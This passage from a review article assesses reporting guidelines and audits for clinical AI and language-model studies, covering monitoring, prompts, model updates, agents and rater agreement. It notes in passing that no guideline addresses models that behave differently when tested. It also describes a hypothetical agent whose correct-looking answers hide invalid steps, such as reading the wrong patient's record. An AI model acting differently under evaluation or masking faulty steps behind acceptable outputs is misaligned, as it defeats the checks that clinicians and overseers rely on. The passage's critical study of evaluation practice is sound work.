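| EU AI Act | Manufacturers and hospitals | Manufacturers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life. Hospitals must monitor it in use, keep its logs and suspend it if it appears dangerous | Not yet applicable to medical devices |
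| FDA reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and from manufacturers also certain malfunctions | Binding |
| FDA draft guidance on AI device software, January 2025 | Manufacturers | A description, in the application to sell a device, of how they will monitor its performance | Recommendation |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, September 2025 | Hospitals | Continuing quality checks on AI tools, one of seven elements | Voluntary |

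Of these, only the AI Act would legally require hospitals to monitor an AI system continuously. Its duties for medical devices were originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by a year.

Incident reporting is a poor substitute for monitoring because a report starts with somebody noticing that a device may have harmed a particular patient. In the mammogram example, the drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% causes seven extra missed cancers over 14 months. Each one looks like the misses already expected at 90%, so only counting the misses would reveal the change.

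Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, observe that regulators in the EU, the UK and the US emphasise monitoring throughout a model's life but do not give users clear instructions on how to structure the documentation. For radiotherapy, the paper proposes a model card, a standard form describing a model. It has 198 fields, of which 131 are compulsory, including observed limitations. The card has its own version number, so a team can add limitations it discovers while using the model, which is much harder to do in a journal article.

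### Whether guidelines can cover only papers

Guideline developers can reply that monitoring is outside their scope, because a reporting guideline covers what papers report, not how hospitals act. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Barragán-Montero and colleagues, who are not defending the checklists, also write that the checklists "are not intended to support model deployment or routine use".

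CONSORT-AI is a reporting guideline, so it cannot be expected to make hospitals monitor their software. A trial team may have no connection with the hospitals that later buy the product, and a journal cannot inspect a ward. But that does not explain why authors should be free to leave out whether a monitoring plan exists, because stating that is reporting.

The guidelines already require authors to report many things they did not do. CONSORT-AI's item 19 requires authors who did not analyse errors to explain why. TRIPOD+AI requires them to say so if they prepared no protocol, did not register the study or did not involve patients. Having to report that a study was not registered may lead authors to register their next one.

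The 2010 version of CONSORT, which CONSORT-AI extends, is an even closer precedent. It covers interim analyses and stopping guidelines, which set the conditions for ending a trial early. Readers can therefore learn what would have made the team stop using the software on trial participants, but not what would make a hospital stop using it on later patients.

The guidelines also cover a model's future use, for example in item 27a of TRIPOD+AI, which concerns instructions for users. Collins and colleagues recommend the checklist to clinicians deciding whether a model's description is detailed enough for them to buy or use it, and consider it relevant to reports that accompany software. If buyers are among the intended readers, the checklist could reasonably include an item on what happens after purchase.

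A new CONSORT-AI item could read: "State any plan for monitoring the system if it remains in use after the trial, including the outcome, the measure, the threshold for action and who is responsible. If there is no plan, or the authors do not know of one, say so." The item would also suit DECIDE-AI, which covers studies in working hospitals. It would suit TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI less well, because many of their studies concern models that are not about to be used, and authors would keep reporting that there is no plan. For those studies, it is more useful to report the baseline that a hospital would need for monitoring.

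Trial reports might also include empty sentences, such as "the manufacturer will monitor performance in line with regulations". Asking for a limit and a responsible person makes this harder, and a buyer could at least see that an answer was vague. A more serious objection is that nobody would check whether the plan was carried out. Readers can compare a trial protocol with the trial report, but they can't compare a monitoring plan with what was done unless a hospital publishes its results.

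### Reporting the results of monitoring

Hospitals that want to publish monitoring results have no dedicated checklist to follow. *AI as an intervention* calls for new publishing guidelines on continual monitoring, validation and improvement, alongside new rules for regulators. No such project appears on the EQUATOR Network's list of guidelines in preparation that includes AI, or on its *Reporting guidelines under development for observational studies*. A group could be working on such a guideline without having registered it.

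Two registered projects would partly cover monitoring after deployment. CARITS is for interrupted time series, in which researchers take repeated measurements before and after an event. A hospital could use that design to judge whether a software update changed the number of missed fractures. SESAME is for studies of adverse events and medical error. Neither is specific to AI, so a dedicated checklist would still have to cover details such as the software version in use and the source of the confirmed outcomes.

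Such a checklist would first have to define a monitoring study. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed systems, warns that researchers often cite very different kinds of study as if they supported the same claims. For example, it distinguishes between tests of whether a model works in a new setting, direct evidence of how it performs in operation, and research on monitoring methods. By that standard, running an old model on last year's records from another hospital tests whether the model transfers and is not monitoring, even if the paper's title calls it that.

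Consent also complicates monitoring, an ethical tension that *AI as an intervention* raises. A hospital can usually check its own software as part of running a safe service, without asking each patient. If it intends to publish the results, an ethics committee may treat the same work as research. Hospitals might then keep their findings to themselves, and another buyer of the same software would have to wait 14 months to discover the same problem.

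## Guidelines written for language models

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers published at least 137 studies of chatbots giving health advice less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The five AI guidelines suit such studies poorly because their developers wrote them mainly for software that returns a score, a label or a marked scan.

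Three newer checklists are meant to fill the gap. TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD+AI to large language models. CHART, presented by Huo and colleagues, covers chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. REFINE covers language models and other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* presents a fourth checklist, GAMER, whose nine items cover researchers' use of AI in their own work, not tests of clinical systems.

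### What changes when the system writes text

A model's answers can depend on the prompt, the text a person types into it. Adding "You are a cardiologist" to "What causes chest pain?" may change the answer, so a published score reflects the prompt as well as the model. Huo and colleagues report that few of the 137 studies explained how the researchers had developed their prompts. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, and none printed its prompts in full. CHART (item 5b) and REFINE (item 2.3) require authors to provide them. TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to describe how they designed the prompts (9a) and which data they used to do so (9b), but they could do this without printing any prompts.

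Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* attributes this to how a model chooses each next word, or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every option, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions. Chatbot A always gets the same 80 right, while Chatbot B has an 80% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked.

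| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right on one run | 80 | About 80 |
| Questions right on all three of three runs | 80 | About 51 |
| Questions wrong on all three runs | 20 | About 1 |

A study that ran each chatbot only once could not distinguish chatbot A from chatbot B. The difference matters because a hospital could find the 20 questions that chatbot A gets wrong and warn its staff about them, whereas chatbot B might give any patient a wrong answer.

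TRIPOD-LLM (6c) and REFINE (3.1) require authors to report settings such as temperature, which CHART's checklist does not mention. Authors do not always choose these settings. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four language models on 65 questions about medical treatments and left the settings to Ollama, the program that ran the models on a laptop. An Ollama update changed top-p, which limits the model's choice to more likely words, from 1.0 to 0.95. Gumus reports the change, but a less careful author could easily have missed it. Companies that host models can also replace them without notice.

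A language model may also have seen the test questions during training, because developers use vast amounts of public text, which can include exam questions with their answers. Memorising an answer is a shortcut, like an image model recognising a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung. TRIPOD-LLM (5c) requires the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data. REFINE requires the date at which the training data end (1.1) and the date when the test data became public (4.4). CHART has no item on overlap between training and test data.

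Comparing dates does not fully solve the problem. Gumus took the 65 questions from systematic reviews first published after 1 July 2026, later than the training dates that the main commercial developers publish. But for 18 of them, an older version of the same review had already reached the same conclusion, so a model could have learned those answers years earlier. The four models in the study also have no published training dates, so their users could have answered TRIPOD-LLM's item only by saying that the information is unavailable, which the guideline allows.

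### How the three groups worked

| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 26 of 56 invited | 531 of 1,043 invited | 54 of 55 invited |
| Survey rounds | One reported | Two | Two |
| Threshold | Under 50% "essential" led to discussion | 80% | 75% |
| Final decisions | Discussion over two days | Discussion by a panel of 48 | Survey, then six people settled the wording |
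| Start to publication | 10 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| Length | 19 items in 50 parts | 12 items in 39 parts | 44 items |

The starting points differ: the opening of the survey for TRIPOD-LLM, a public announcement for CHART and the deposit of a protocol for REFINE.

Gallifant and colleagues call TRIPOD-LLM's process an "expedited Delphi". The steering group and expert panel drew up 64 candidate items and surveyed experts in March and April 2024. Of the 26 who replied, 20 worked in AI, machine learning, clinical informatics or language processing, and 14 came from North America. The paper reports only one round, so nobody rated the items again after seeing the group's ratings, a step Dalkey considered a defining feature of the Delphi method. The consensus meeting began on 22 April, a day before the survey closed. The team registered the project with the EQUATOR Network only on 2 May,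 after the meeting had ended, and posted its preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, on 25 July.

The panel discussed each item at the meeting until nobody objected. The threshold only marked items for closer discussion. It counted only "essential" ratings, which suits a minimum list better than TRIPOD+AI's rule of also counting "desirable" ones. Gallifant and colleagues published transcripts of the meeting, so readers can check why an item was kept, which they cannot do for CONSORT-AI's repeat vote.

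CHART's developers consulted far more people. They reviewed the 137 chatbot studies and drew 120 candidate items from what the studies reported or left out. Doctors, methodologists, AI researchers, editors, ethicists, regulators and patients then rated the items in two rounds. A panel of 48 met online three times between June and September 2024, for 12 hours in total. It included four patient partners according to Huo and colleagues, or three according to the parallel paper by the CHART Collaborative (2025), *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*.

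The 80% threshold was lenient because "maybe include" counted as support, and the panel made the final decisions anyway, without voting. It had about five minutes for each of the 140 items, so it presumably approved many with little debate. Afterwards, researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tested the draft on published papers and asked only for minor changes.

REFINE took the least time to develop. A three-person steering committee deposited the protocol for *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) in August 2025 and published the checklist on 26 February 2026. About 68% of the contributors specialised in AI for radiology, and 51% were from Germany or the United States. All 54 panellists completed both rounds, perhaps partly because the invitations explained how to qualify as a co-author.

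All 39 original items passed in the first round, and the nine new ones passed in the second. Panellists could vote to keep an item, keep it with changes or remove it, and both "keep" answers counted towards the 75%. People usually say yes when asked whether to keep a sensible request, so the survey did little to separate essential items from useful ones. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that nobody outside the project tested the checklist before publication.

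### The four safety matters again

The table lists the items that come closest to each of the four matters.

| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 16c | None directly | 5.4, 6.4 |
| Model updating | 6a, 7c, 18 | 3a, 6b | 1.1, 5.6, 5.8 |
| Failures that look like success | 5c, 7a | 10b, 10c | 4.4, 5.4, 5.5 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | None | None | 6.5, in part |

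For a chatbot, distribution shift involves differences in how people write as well as in who they are. Gallifant and colleagues warn that such shifts can be harder to predict than in older models because they depend on the user. TRIPOD-LLM's item 16c requires authors to compare important clinical variables in the development and evaluation data, but only in studies with clinical outcomes and only "if available". A company that sells access to a model is unlikely to have released that information about its development data. The closest item in CHART (5a i) covers the source of the prompts, which at least shows whether the questions came from patients or from the investigators.

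REFINE goes further than any of the older guidelines by requiring authors to state clinical situations in which nobody should use the model, such as patient groups it does not support (Item 6.4). Item 5.4 covers results for subgroups, including different institutions and regions.

Item 18 of TRIPOD-LLM begins "If applicable, report the results from any LLM updating". Gallifant and colleagues write in their discussion that studies should record whether the model stayed frozen during data collection, but the checklist does not include this. Item 5.8 of REFINE covers comparisons between model versions if authors made them or if they are relevant to the study period.

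CHART has the most useful requirement for company-hosted models. Authors must report the model's version and the date it was released or last updated (3a), along with the full date, city and country of their queries (6b). Authors who don't notice an update can still report the date of each query, and readers can compare those dates with the company's release notes.

CHART also addresses misleading answers most directly. Authors must describe how wrong responses differed from the reference standard (10b) and report their evaluation of "potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses" (10c). REFINE's item 5.5 requires them to explain how they found and classified errors such as invented facts. TRIPOD-LLM's item 7a covers the presence and type of errors, but only for certain tasks, such as answering questions and summarising. It is not marked for the guideline's conversational agent category,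 so an author who put a chatbot study in that category alone could skip it. Most would probably also choose question answering, since the categories overlap.

TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE do not require studies to report how often users accepted wrong answers. DECIDE-AI's item on agreement comes closer to this, though it is four years older than REFINE. REFINE's item 6.3 gives increased clinician confidence as an example of added value, but a fluent wrong answer can also increase confidence. None of the three has an item on models that behave differently when tested. This omission is understandable for TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, whose panels had finished by September 2024, but less so for REFINE, which started a year later. Printed prompts partly help, because outsiders can use them to judge how much a study resembled an exam.

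Monitoring after deployment is again almost absent from these guidelines. Gallifant and colleagues place the reliability of deployed models outside the scope of their paper, and CHART covers studies that end once evaluators have scored the answers. REFINE's item 6.5 mentions "monitoring protocols", but its examples are automatic safety filters and human review of unsafe outputs. These catch individual bad answers but would not reveal that a model had become less accurate over six months.

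### Revising a living guideline

Developers of a living guideline revise it item by item as evidence arrives. Under TRIPOD-LLM's procedure, anyone can comment through the guideline's websites or a public code repository. An expert panel meets every three months to consider the comments and new research, the steering committee drafts changes, and the panel approves them. The panel can leave an item alone, change it, merge it, split it or retire it. That list does not include adding an item, although the paper elsewhere invites suggestions for new ones. Authors should cite the version they used.

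CHART's steering group planned to search the literature and meet every six months until the end of 2026. Any change needs approval from at least 90% of a standing panel of 14, so two members can block it. Huo and colleagues chose the high threshold because frequent votes increase the chance of adopting a bad change by accident. The threshold also makes it hard to add items on new risks. REFINE's developers plan a formal review every two years, which would put the first in 2028.

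TRIPOD-LLM does not appear to have changed since publication. Its panel should have met about seven times by December 2026 under its own schedule, and it promised to announce new versions on the EQUATOR Network's website. The network's entry for the guideline by Gallifant and colleagues lists only the January 2025 paper and gives 10 January 2025 as its last update. The panel may have met and decided against changes, or updated the guideline's own site but not the network's entry. Either way, researchers who rely on the journal article or the EQUATOR library are using a checklist from early 2025.

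### Narrow panels and too many checklists

The fast development of TRIPOD-LLM does not seem to have reduced its authority much so far. Gumus follows it for reporting, and *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a systematic review, used it to judge published studies. Its authority probably comes more from the TRIPOD name, the presence of Collins and Moons on its steering group and its early publication than from the 26 people who answered the survey. Gallifant and colleagues concede that the fast process may have limited the breadth of input, and they offer the living procedure as the remedy. The lack of visible revisions is therefore a bigger problem than it would be for a guideline developed with wide consultation from the start.

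A panel's narrow membership can affect what ends up on the checklist. REFINE's organisers recruited from imaging, machine learning, informatics, methodology and journal editing, with no category for patients, and their checklist has no item on patient and public involvement. CHART's panel included patient partners, and its checklist has two such items, one for writing the prompts and one for evaluating the answers. Membership may not fully explain the difference, because REFINE's developers expect authors to use it alongside other guidelines. Still, a radiology-heavy panel could produce good items on temperature and data leakage without anyone asking what patients would want to know.

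The bigger practical problem is that the guidelines overlap. A team that tests how well a chatbot answers patients' questions about surgery falls within the scope of all three. TRIPOD-LLM has 32 parts that apply to every study, CHART has 39 and REFINE 44, so the team would have to complete at least 115 entries, many of them nearly the same. The guidelines even require different dates to identify the model. TRIPOD-LLM requires the last date of training, CHART the date of release or last update, and REFINE both the release date and the end date of the training data.

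Guideline developers can misread the scope of one another's guidelines. The REFINE paper describes TRIPOD-LLM as concerned specifically with diagnostic and prognostic prediction models, but TRIPOD-LLM also covers summarising, translation and answering questions. Authors have similar trouble telling which guideline applies to their work. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, which describes a method that uses language models to compare clinical guidelines on penile cancer, reports the AI's role with CHART and marks the items that did not fit as partial or not applicable. GAMER, which is for AI as a research tool, looks like a better match.

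More checklists are on the way. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* is the protocol for COREQ+LLM, which will cover qualitative research, such as interview studies, that uses language models. There is a reasonable case for specialised lists, since interview studies and chatbot tests raise different questions. But the groups could agree on one short core for identifying a model, covering its version, dates, settings and prompts, and each guideline could then add only what its own type of study needs. Collins worked on both TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, so at least two of the teams already have a member in common.

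### Systems that act

All three guidelines mainly suit a model that receives a prompt and returns an answer, but an agent does more. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* defines an agent as a system built around a language model that plans and acts towards a goal, checks its progress, remembers intermediate results and uses outside tools. In a hospital, an agent might search a patient's record, look up a drug interaction and draft a prescription without anyone prompting each step.

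*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that an AI agent's apparently correct final answer may conceal invalid steps, such as choosing the wrong imaging tool on the way to an acceptable diagnosis. Suppose an agent recommends a suitable antibiotic for 95 of 100 patients, but for ten of those 95 it opened the wrong person's allergy record and the recommendation was suitable only by chance. A table of final answers would show 95% success, while a record of the agent's actions would show that it did the job properly for only 85 patients.

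Gumus's study tested agents that searched two medical databases before answering. Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor CHART has a dedicated item for the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and limits, or for AI models that judge the answers. The harness and the choice of judge both affected Gumus's results. When Gumus hid the source reviews from the agents, doubling the number of messages each could use changed their ranking. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 94% of decisions in the main test, but most of their disagreements were over one penalty, for citing irrelevant sources, which changed the rankings.

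REFINE covers part of this by requiring authors to name any outside tools the model used (1.3), say whether it remembered earlier conversations (2.5) and report any use of another model as a judge (5.1). REFINE has no item on which actions the agent was free to take, when it had to stop or who could overrule it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, recommends that study protocols specify all of these, as well as the permitted data and tools and when human review is required.

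Other recent documents address related problems. *ACORN* (2026) is a checklist for researchers who use AI agents in their own work, and CHAI has published a guide for people who build or introduce healthcare agents. *AGENT-O* (2026), which proposes a standard description for health agents, found that publications reported tests and benchmarks better than they reported how the agents ran, who governed them and where their information came from.

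The nursing review's list could become a checklist item almost as it stands, if it also asked for a record of what the agent did. Full logs may be long and contain patient data, so authors could publish a count of each type of action, with details of any that a person had to stop or reverse. TRIPOD-LLM's panel could adopt such an item quickly, because it can call a special review when the field changes in a major and unexpected way.

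## Whether published studies follow the guidelines

Audits differ widely on how well reports of clinical AI trials follow CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* covers 65 trials, and the median trial met 90% of the checklist. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 trial reports, all but one of them on language models, and found that the reports fully addressed about half of the AI items. The two audits covered different trials and used different scoring rules.

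### How an auditor scores a paper

An auditor checks a paper against the checklist and marks each item as reported or missing. The auditor must first decide which items to count, whether to give credit for partly reported items, and how to handle items that do not apply.

Each decision can change the result a lot. Suppose an auditor checks whether 65 trials report an analysis of performance errors. Twenty do, 15 should have but did not, and the auditor thinks the item does not apply to the other 30. If those 30 count as compliant, adherence is 50 out of 65, or 77%. If the auditor leaves them out, it is 20 out of 35, or 57%. The 65-trial review counted such trials as compliant, while Ko and colleagues left them out. The review's actual figure for this item is also 77%, but its table does not separate the trials that reported an analysis from those where the item did not apply.

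The reviewers also differed on what counted as a complete answer. Ko and colleagues turned each requirement in CONSORT-AI's checklist and explanatory text into a closed question, and gave credit for an item only if a paper answered every question for it. For the source and selection of input data, a paper had to explain how the researchers acquired, selected and preprocessed the data. Only 12% of reports did all three. With partial credit, the average rose to 46%. The 65-trial review, which used the checklist's shorter wording, found that 97% of trials reported the same item.

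### Four audits of randomised trials

Two other reviews applied CONSORT-AI to trials. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, checked 41 trials against the 11 new items. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, checked 19 trials against all 14 AI items, and 21 protocols against SPIRIT-AI. The table gives the share of trials that met each of four items.

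| Audit | Trial reports | Software version | Performance errors | Access to the system or code | Poor-quality input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41 | – | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* | 65 | 20% | 77% | 42% | 63% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 19 | 63% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Ko and colleagues | 74 | 23% | 36% | 42% | 0% |

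Plana and colleagues name the other three items as the most common gaps, so the version item was reported at least as often as those. No trial in their sample met all 11 items, and 13 met eight or more. Zhong and colleagues found that the trials adequately reported 65% of the items and the protocols 68%. Ko and colleagues found that the reports in their sample fully covered 500 of the 1,027 applicable items (49%). The 90% in the 65-trial review includes the 37 ordinary CONSORT items. The median for the 14 AI items alone was 86%.

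Access to the system or its code is poorly reported in every audit, even though authors can satisfy that item without sharing anything. Four out of five trials in the 65-trial review failed to report the system's version, which takes only a few words. Performance errors were poorly reported under every scoring rule except the generous one.

Some of the low scores that Plana and colleagues found can be explained by when the trials were published. Of their 41 trials, 25 had appeared by the end of 2020, and CONSORT-AI came out only in September of that year. The 65-trial review excluded papers submitted before the guideline existed. But the two samples overlap, and both include, for example, a Danish trial of software that helps emergency dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. Much of the gap on performance errors, 7% in Plana and colleagues' review against 77% in the other, is therefore probably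 due to how the reviews scored the trials.

Several of CONSORT-AI's developers, including Xiaoxuan Liu, Alastair Denniston and Gary Collins, co-wrote the 65-trial review. They knew what each item was supposed to mean, which should make their scores more accurate, but they also had an interest in a good result. They did report problems with their own checklist. The reviewers disagreed about where the entry criteria for data end and the handling of poor data begins. Some endoscopy software automatically rejects images it cannot process, so the item on poor data may not apply to it. They also struggled to say what would count as a performance error by a therapy chatbot, apart from an obviously nonsensical reply.

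Ko and colleagues argue that the checklist itself causes some of the gaps in reports of language model trials. None of the 72 reports to which the item on poor-quality input applied met it in full. Engineers can define in advance when a scan is too blurred to use, but they can't do the same for a patient's vague question to a chatbot, and each new message in a long conversation adds unscreened input. A trial report could still state which languages the system accepts, what users should not type into it, and what happened when they did.

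In the same audit, all 23 reports of trials in which clinicians used the system explained how its output affected decisions. Only 6 of the 38 reports of trials in which patients or other lay people used it explained this, although these users are the least able to spot a wrong answer.

### Prediction models and early clinical studies

Most audits against TRIPOD and TRIPOD+AI find adherence between a third and two thirds. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a 2026 review of 53 studies, found average adherence of 34%. The 22 machine-learning studies averaged 28% and the 31 that used conventional statistics averaged 38%, but the reviewers scored the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and the others against the older TRIPOD. Many of the machine-learning studies were probably also published before TRIPOD+AI, so the ten-point gap is weak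 evidence that those researchers were more careless.

Two other reviews found higher scores. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* reports a median of 65% across 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports an average of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients.

Studies did poorly on some items that bear on safety, which the averages don't show. In the oesophageal cancer review, about 36% of the studies with data from several centres measured how much the centres differed, 17% considered fairness, and 23% shared their code. In the sexual health review, 18% of studies dealt with variation in the model's performance and 14% reported updating the model. The 14% is hard to interpret, because a team that never updated its model had nothing to report. *Mortality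 Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found more basic gaps. None of the 50 studies it reviewed explained whether the sample was large enough, and 26 did not mention missing data.

DECIDE-AI has fewer audits. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored studies of AI for glaucoma, many of them published in 2021, the year before the guideline. Papers from medical journals scored higher than those from engineering or mathematics, where authors are less used to such checklists. The scores are a useful baseline, but they cannot measure compliance for studies published before the guideline. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* also used DECIDE-AI to assess studies, but it included only six, too few to show a trend.

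STARD-AI is barely a year old. Most published diagnostic studies were designed before it existed, and many were also written before then, so an audit today would have the same problem as the glaucoma review.

### Whether two raters would give the same score

An adherence figure means little if another rater would have produced a different one. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

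kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater marks 90% of items as reported, they would agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

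Ko and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, and the oesophageal cancer review reports an average of 0.95. Both are high, but in each case the raters belonged to one team. Ko and colleagues' two raters had also written the scoring questions, so they had settled many disagreements before they started scoring.

Agreement between teams is a harder test. For *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) rescored the 41 trials from Plana and colleagues' review. The kappa between the two teams was 0.65, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the earlier team had marked some items wrongly.

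The worst result comes from a radiotherapy study described by Barragán-Montero and colleagues, in which six specialists independently scored ten papers using versions of TRIPOD and of PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. The team had first reworded the checklists and practised on two other papers. Even so, agreement was not detectably better than chance for 41 of the 61 items, and only two items reached a kappa of 0.4. Barragán-Montero and colleagues summarise the agreement as no better than chance, and blame ambiguous wording and questions that combine several requests.

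The finding suggests that a difference of five or ten points between two reviews by separate teams may be due to the raters. It doesn't prove that all adherence scores are arbitrary, because ten papers are too few to detect modest agreement, and the papers concerned software that outlines tumours or plans treatment, which neither tool was written for.

*Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* reports that training significantly improved raters' agreement on PROBAST's overall verdict and on two of the tool's sections. The raters applied PROBAST before and after training sessions with guidance written for melanoma studies. Before training, agreement on the overall verdict was 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement was highest, at about 0.5, on how the studies had defined their outcome, which takes less judgement.

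Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models could do the scoring. In April 2024 they gave the 41 trial reports to six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best, a version of GPT-4, gave the same answer as Plana and colleagues' raters on 86.5% of items, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%. These percentages measure the models' agreement with the raters, not how well the trials followed CONSORT-AI.

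The 86.5% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. The models did poorly on the item about error analysis, even though a program that always answered "missing" would have matched the human raters on 93% of trials, because 38 of the 41 trials had no such analysis. The models also confused criteria for patients with criteria for data, in one case extracting an age range where the right answer was a minimum image resolution. All six models are now more than two years old, so newer ones may well do better, but they would still need a human standard to follow, and the human teams disagreed with each other.

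### Full marks without an analysis of errors

A paper can satisfy some items by stating that the authors did not do the relevant analysis. CONSORT-AI's item 19 lets authors explain why they did no error analysis, so a sentence such as "We did not analyse errors because the software was already approved" would meet it. DECIDE-AI treats learning curves the same way.

If an audit of 100 trial reports found that 30 included an error analysis, 60 explained why there was none, and 10 did not mention the subject, adherence to item 19 would be 90%. A hospital would still learn nothing from 70 of the reports about how the software fails.

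The rule is reasonable, because a reader who learns that nobody looked for errors knows to be careful. The problem is more with audits that count trials that analysed errors together with trials that only said they had not. Auditors could easily publish both the share of trials that met the item and the share that analysed errors.

Few authors seem to take the option of explaining why they did no analysis. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, only 2 of 19 trials met item 19, and the other 17 neither reported an analysis nor explained its absence. Of the 21 protocols, five planned an analysis or gave a reason for not having one. An author who knew the checklist and wanted to avoid the work would have written the one-sentence explanation. It is more likely that most of these authors had not read the item or did not think it applied to them.

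Authors can also answer an item without giving readers what they need. Ko and colleagues counted "GPT-4" as a partial answer on the model's version, because several releases that perform differently have had that name. A reviewer who marks only yes or no might accept it, which could be one reason Zhong and colleagues found versions reported in 63% of the 19 trials they reviewed, eight of which were of language models.

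### Whether checklists improve papers

Liu and colleagues write that the original CONSORT has had "a substantial positive impact" on trial reports. Testing such a claim by comparing papers from before and after a checklist appears can mislead, because reporting may have been improving anyway as journals hired statisticians and began to insist on trial registration. Comparing authors who use a checklist with authors who do not can also mislead, because careful authors are more likely to use one.

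The CONSORT-AI audits also cannot separate the effect of the guideline from the care taken by the teams that used it. In the 65-trial review, the ten trials that declared use of CONSORT-AI had a median score of 96%, and the 41 that declared no guideline had 84%. The same review suggests that carefulness explains part of that gap. Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT 2010 checklist, which contains nothing about AI, reported 86% of the AI items, against 79% in journals that required no checklist. CONSORT 2010 is unlikely to have caused that difference directly. Stricter editors or better-organised research teams are more plausible causes, and they would also raise the scores of trials that declared CONSORT-AI.

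Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. After correction for the number of comparisons, the two groups clearly differed on only two items, which cover access to the system and people's role in handling its input. They did not differ detectably in reporting the system's version or performance errors, but nine reports are too few to rule out a real difference.

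Reporting has not clearly improved over time. In the 65-trial review, scores showed no significant trend in the two years after CONSORT-AI came out, and their weak correlation with date was negative. Ko and colleagues found no item whose reporting differed by year of publication between 2023 and 2026.

Many of the 65 trials omitted older CONSORT items, even though CONSORT was more than 20 years old when the trials appeared. Only 51% reported who generated the random sequence, enrolled participants and assigned them to groups, and 31% said where to find the full protocol.

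None of the four audits could separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of careful authors, so they cannot establish that requiring CONSORT-AI would raise the scores, or by how much. To test this, a journal could randomly assign submitted trials either to editors who return any paper without a completed CONSORT-AI checklist or to the usual process. Raters who did not know the assignment would then score the published versions.

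### Few journals require the AI checklists

Most authors have never had to complete the CONSORT-AI checklist. The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, only two of these journals, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*, required CONSORT-AI, and a third, *Ophthalmology Science*, recommended it. CONSORT 2010 was required by 28 of them. The CONSORT-AI team had written to the editors of more than 110 journals about the new guideline.

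The results were similar in neurology three years later. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) checked the author instructions of 100 journals. Ninety-seven mentioned AI, but only one endorsed reporting guidelines for AI studies, requiring CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. The other journals were probably referring to authors' use of chatbots to write papers, which editors have had to address more urgently.

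Radiology journals often endorse even the general checklists only weakly. In *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals*, 58% of 117 radiology journals endorsed CONSORT in some form, but only 23% did so in the strongest of the survey's categories. For STARD, which covers the diagnostic studies that radiologists often publish, the share in the strongest category was 8%, and for TRIPOD it was 2%.

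### More checklists, of uneven quality

Editors who want to require an AI checklist have a growing number to choose from. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists 27 published between 2020 and 2025. By the dates it gives, five came out in 2020, none in 2021, two each in 2022 and 2023, eight in 2024 and ten in 2025. It covers only free articles in English, so the true number is higher. López Medina and colleagues found 46 frameworks by February 2026, including documents on how to evaluate AI as well as how to report on it.

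The 2026 appraisal scored each checklist with AGREE II, a tool that rates guidelines in six areas on a scale from 0 to 100%. Eleven checklists scored above 97% for the rigour of their development, including CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. Seven scored below 50%, including MINIMAR, a 2020 list of minimum information for medical AI, which got 18%.

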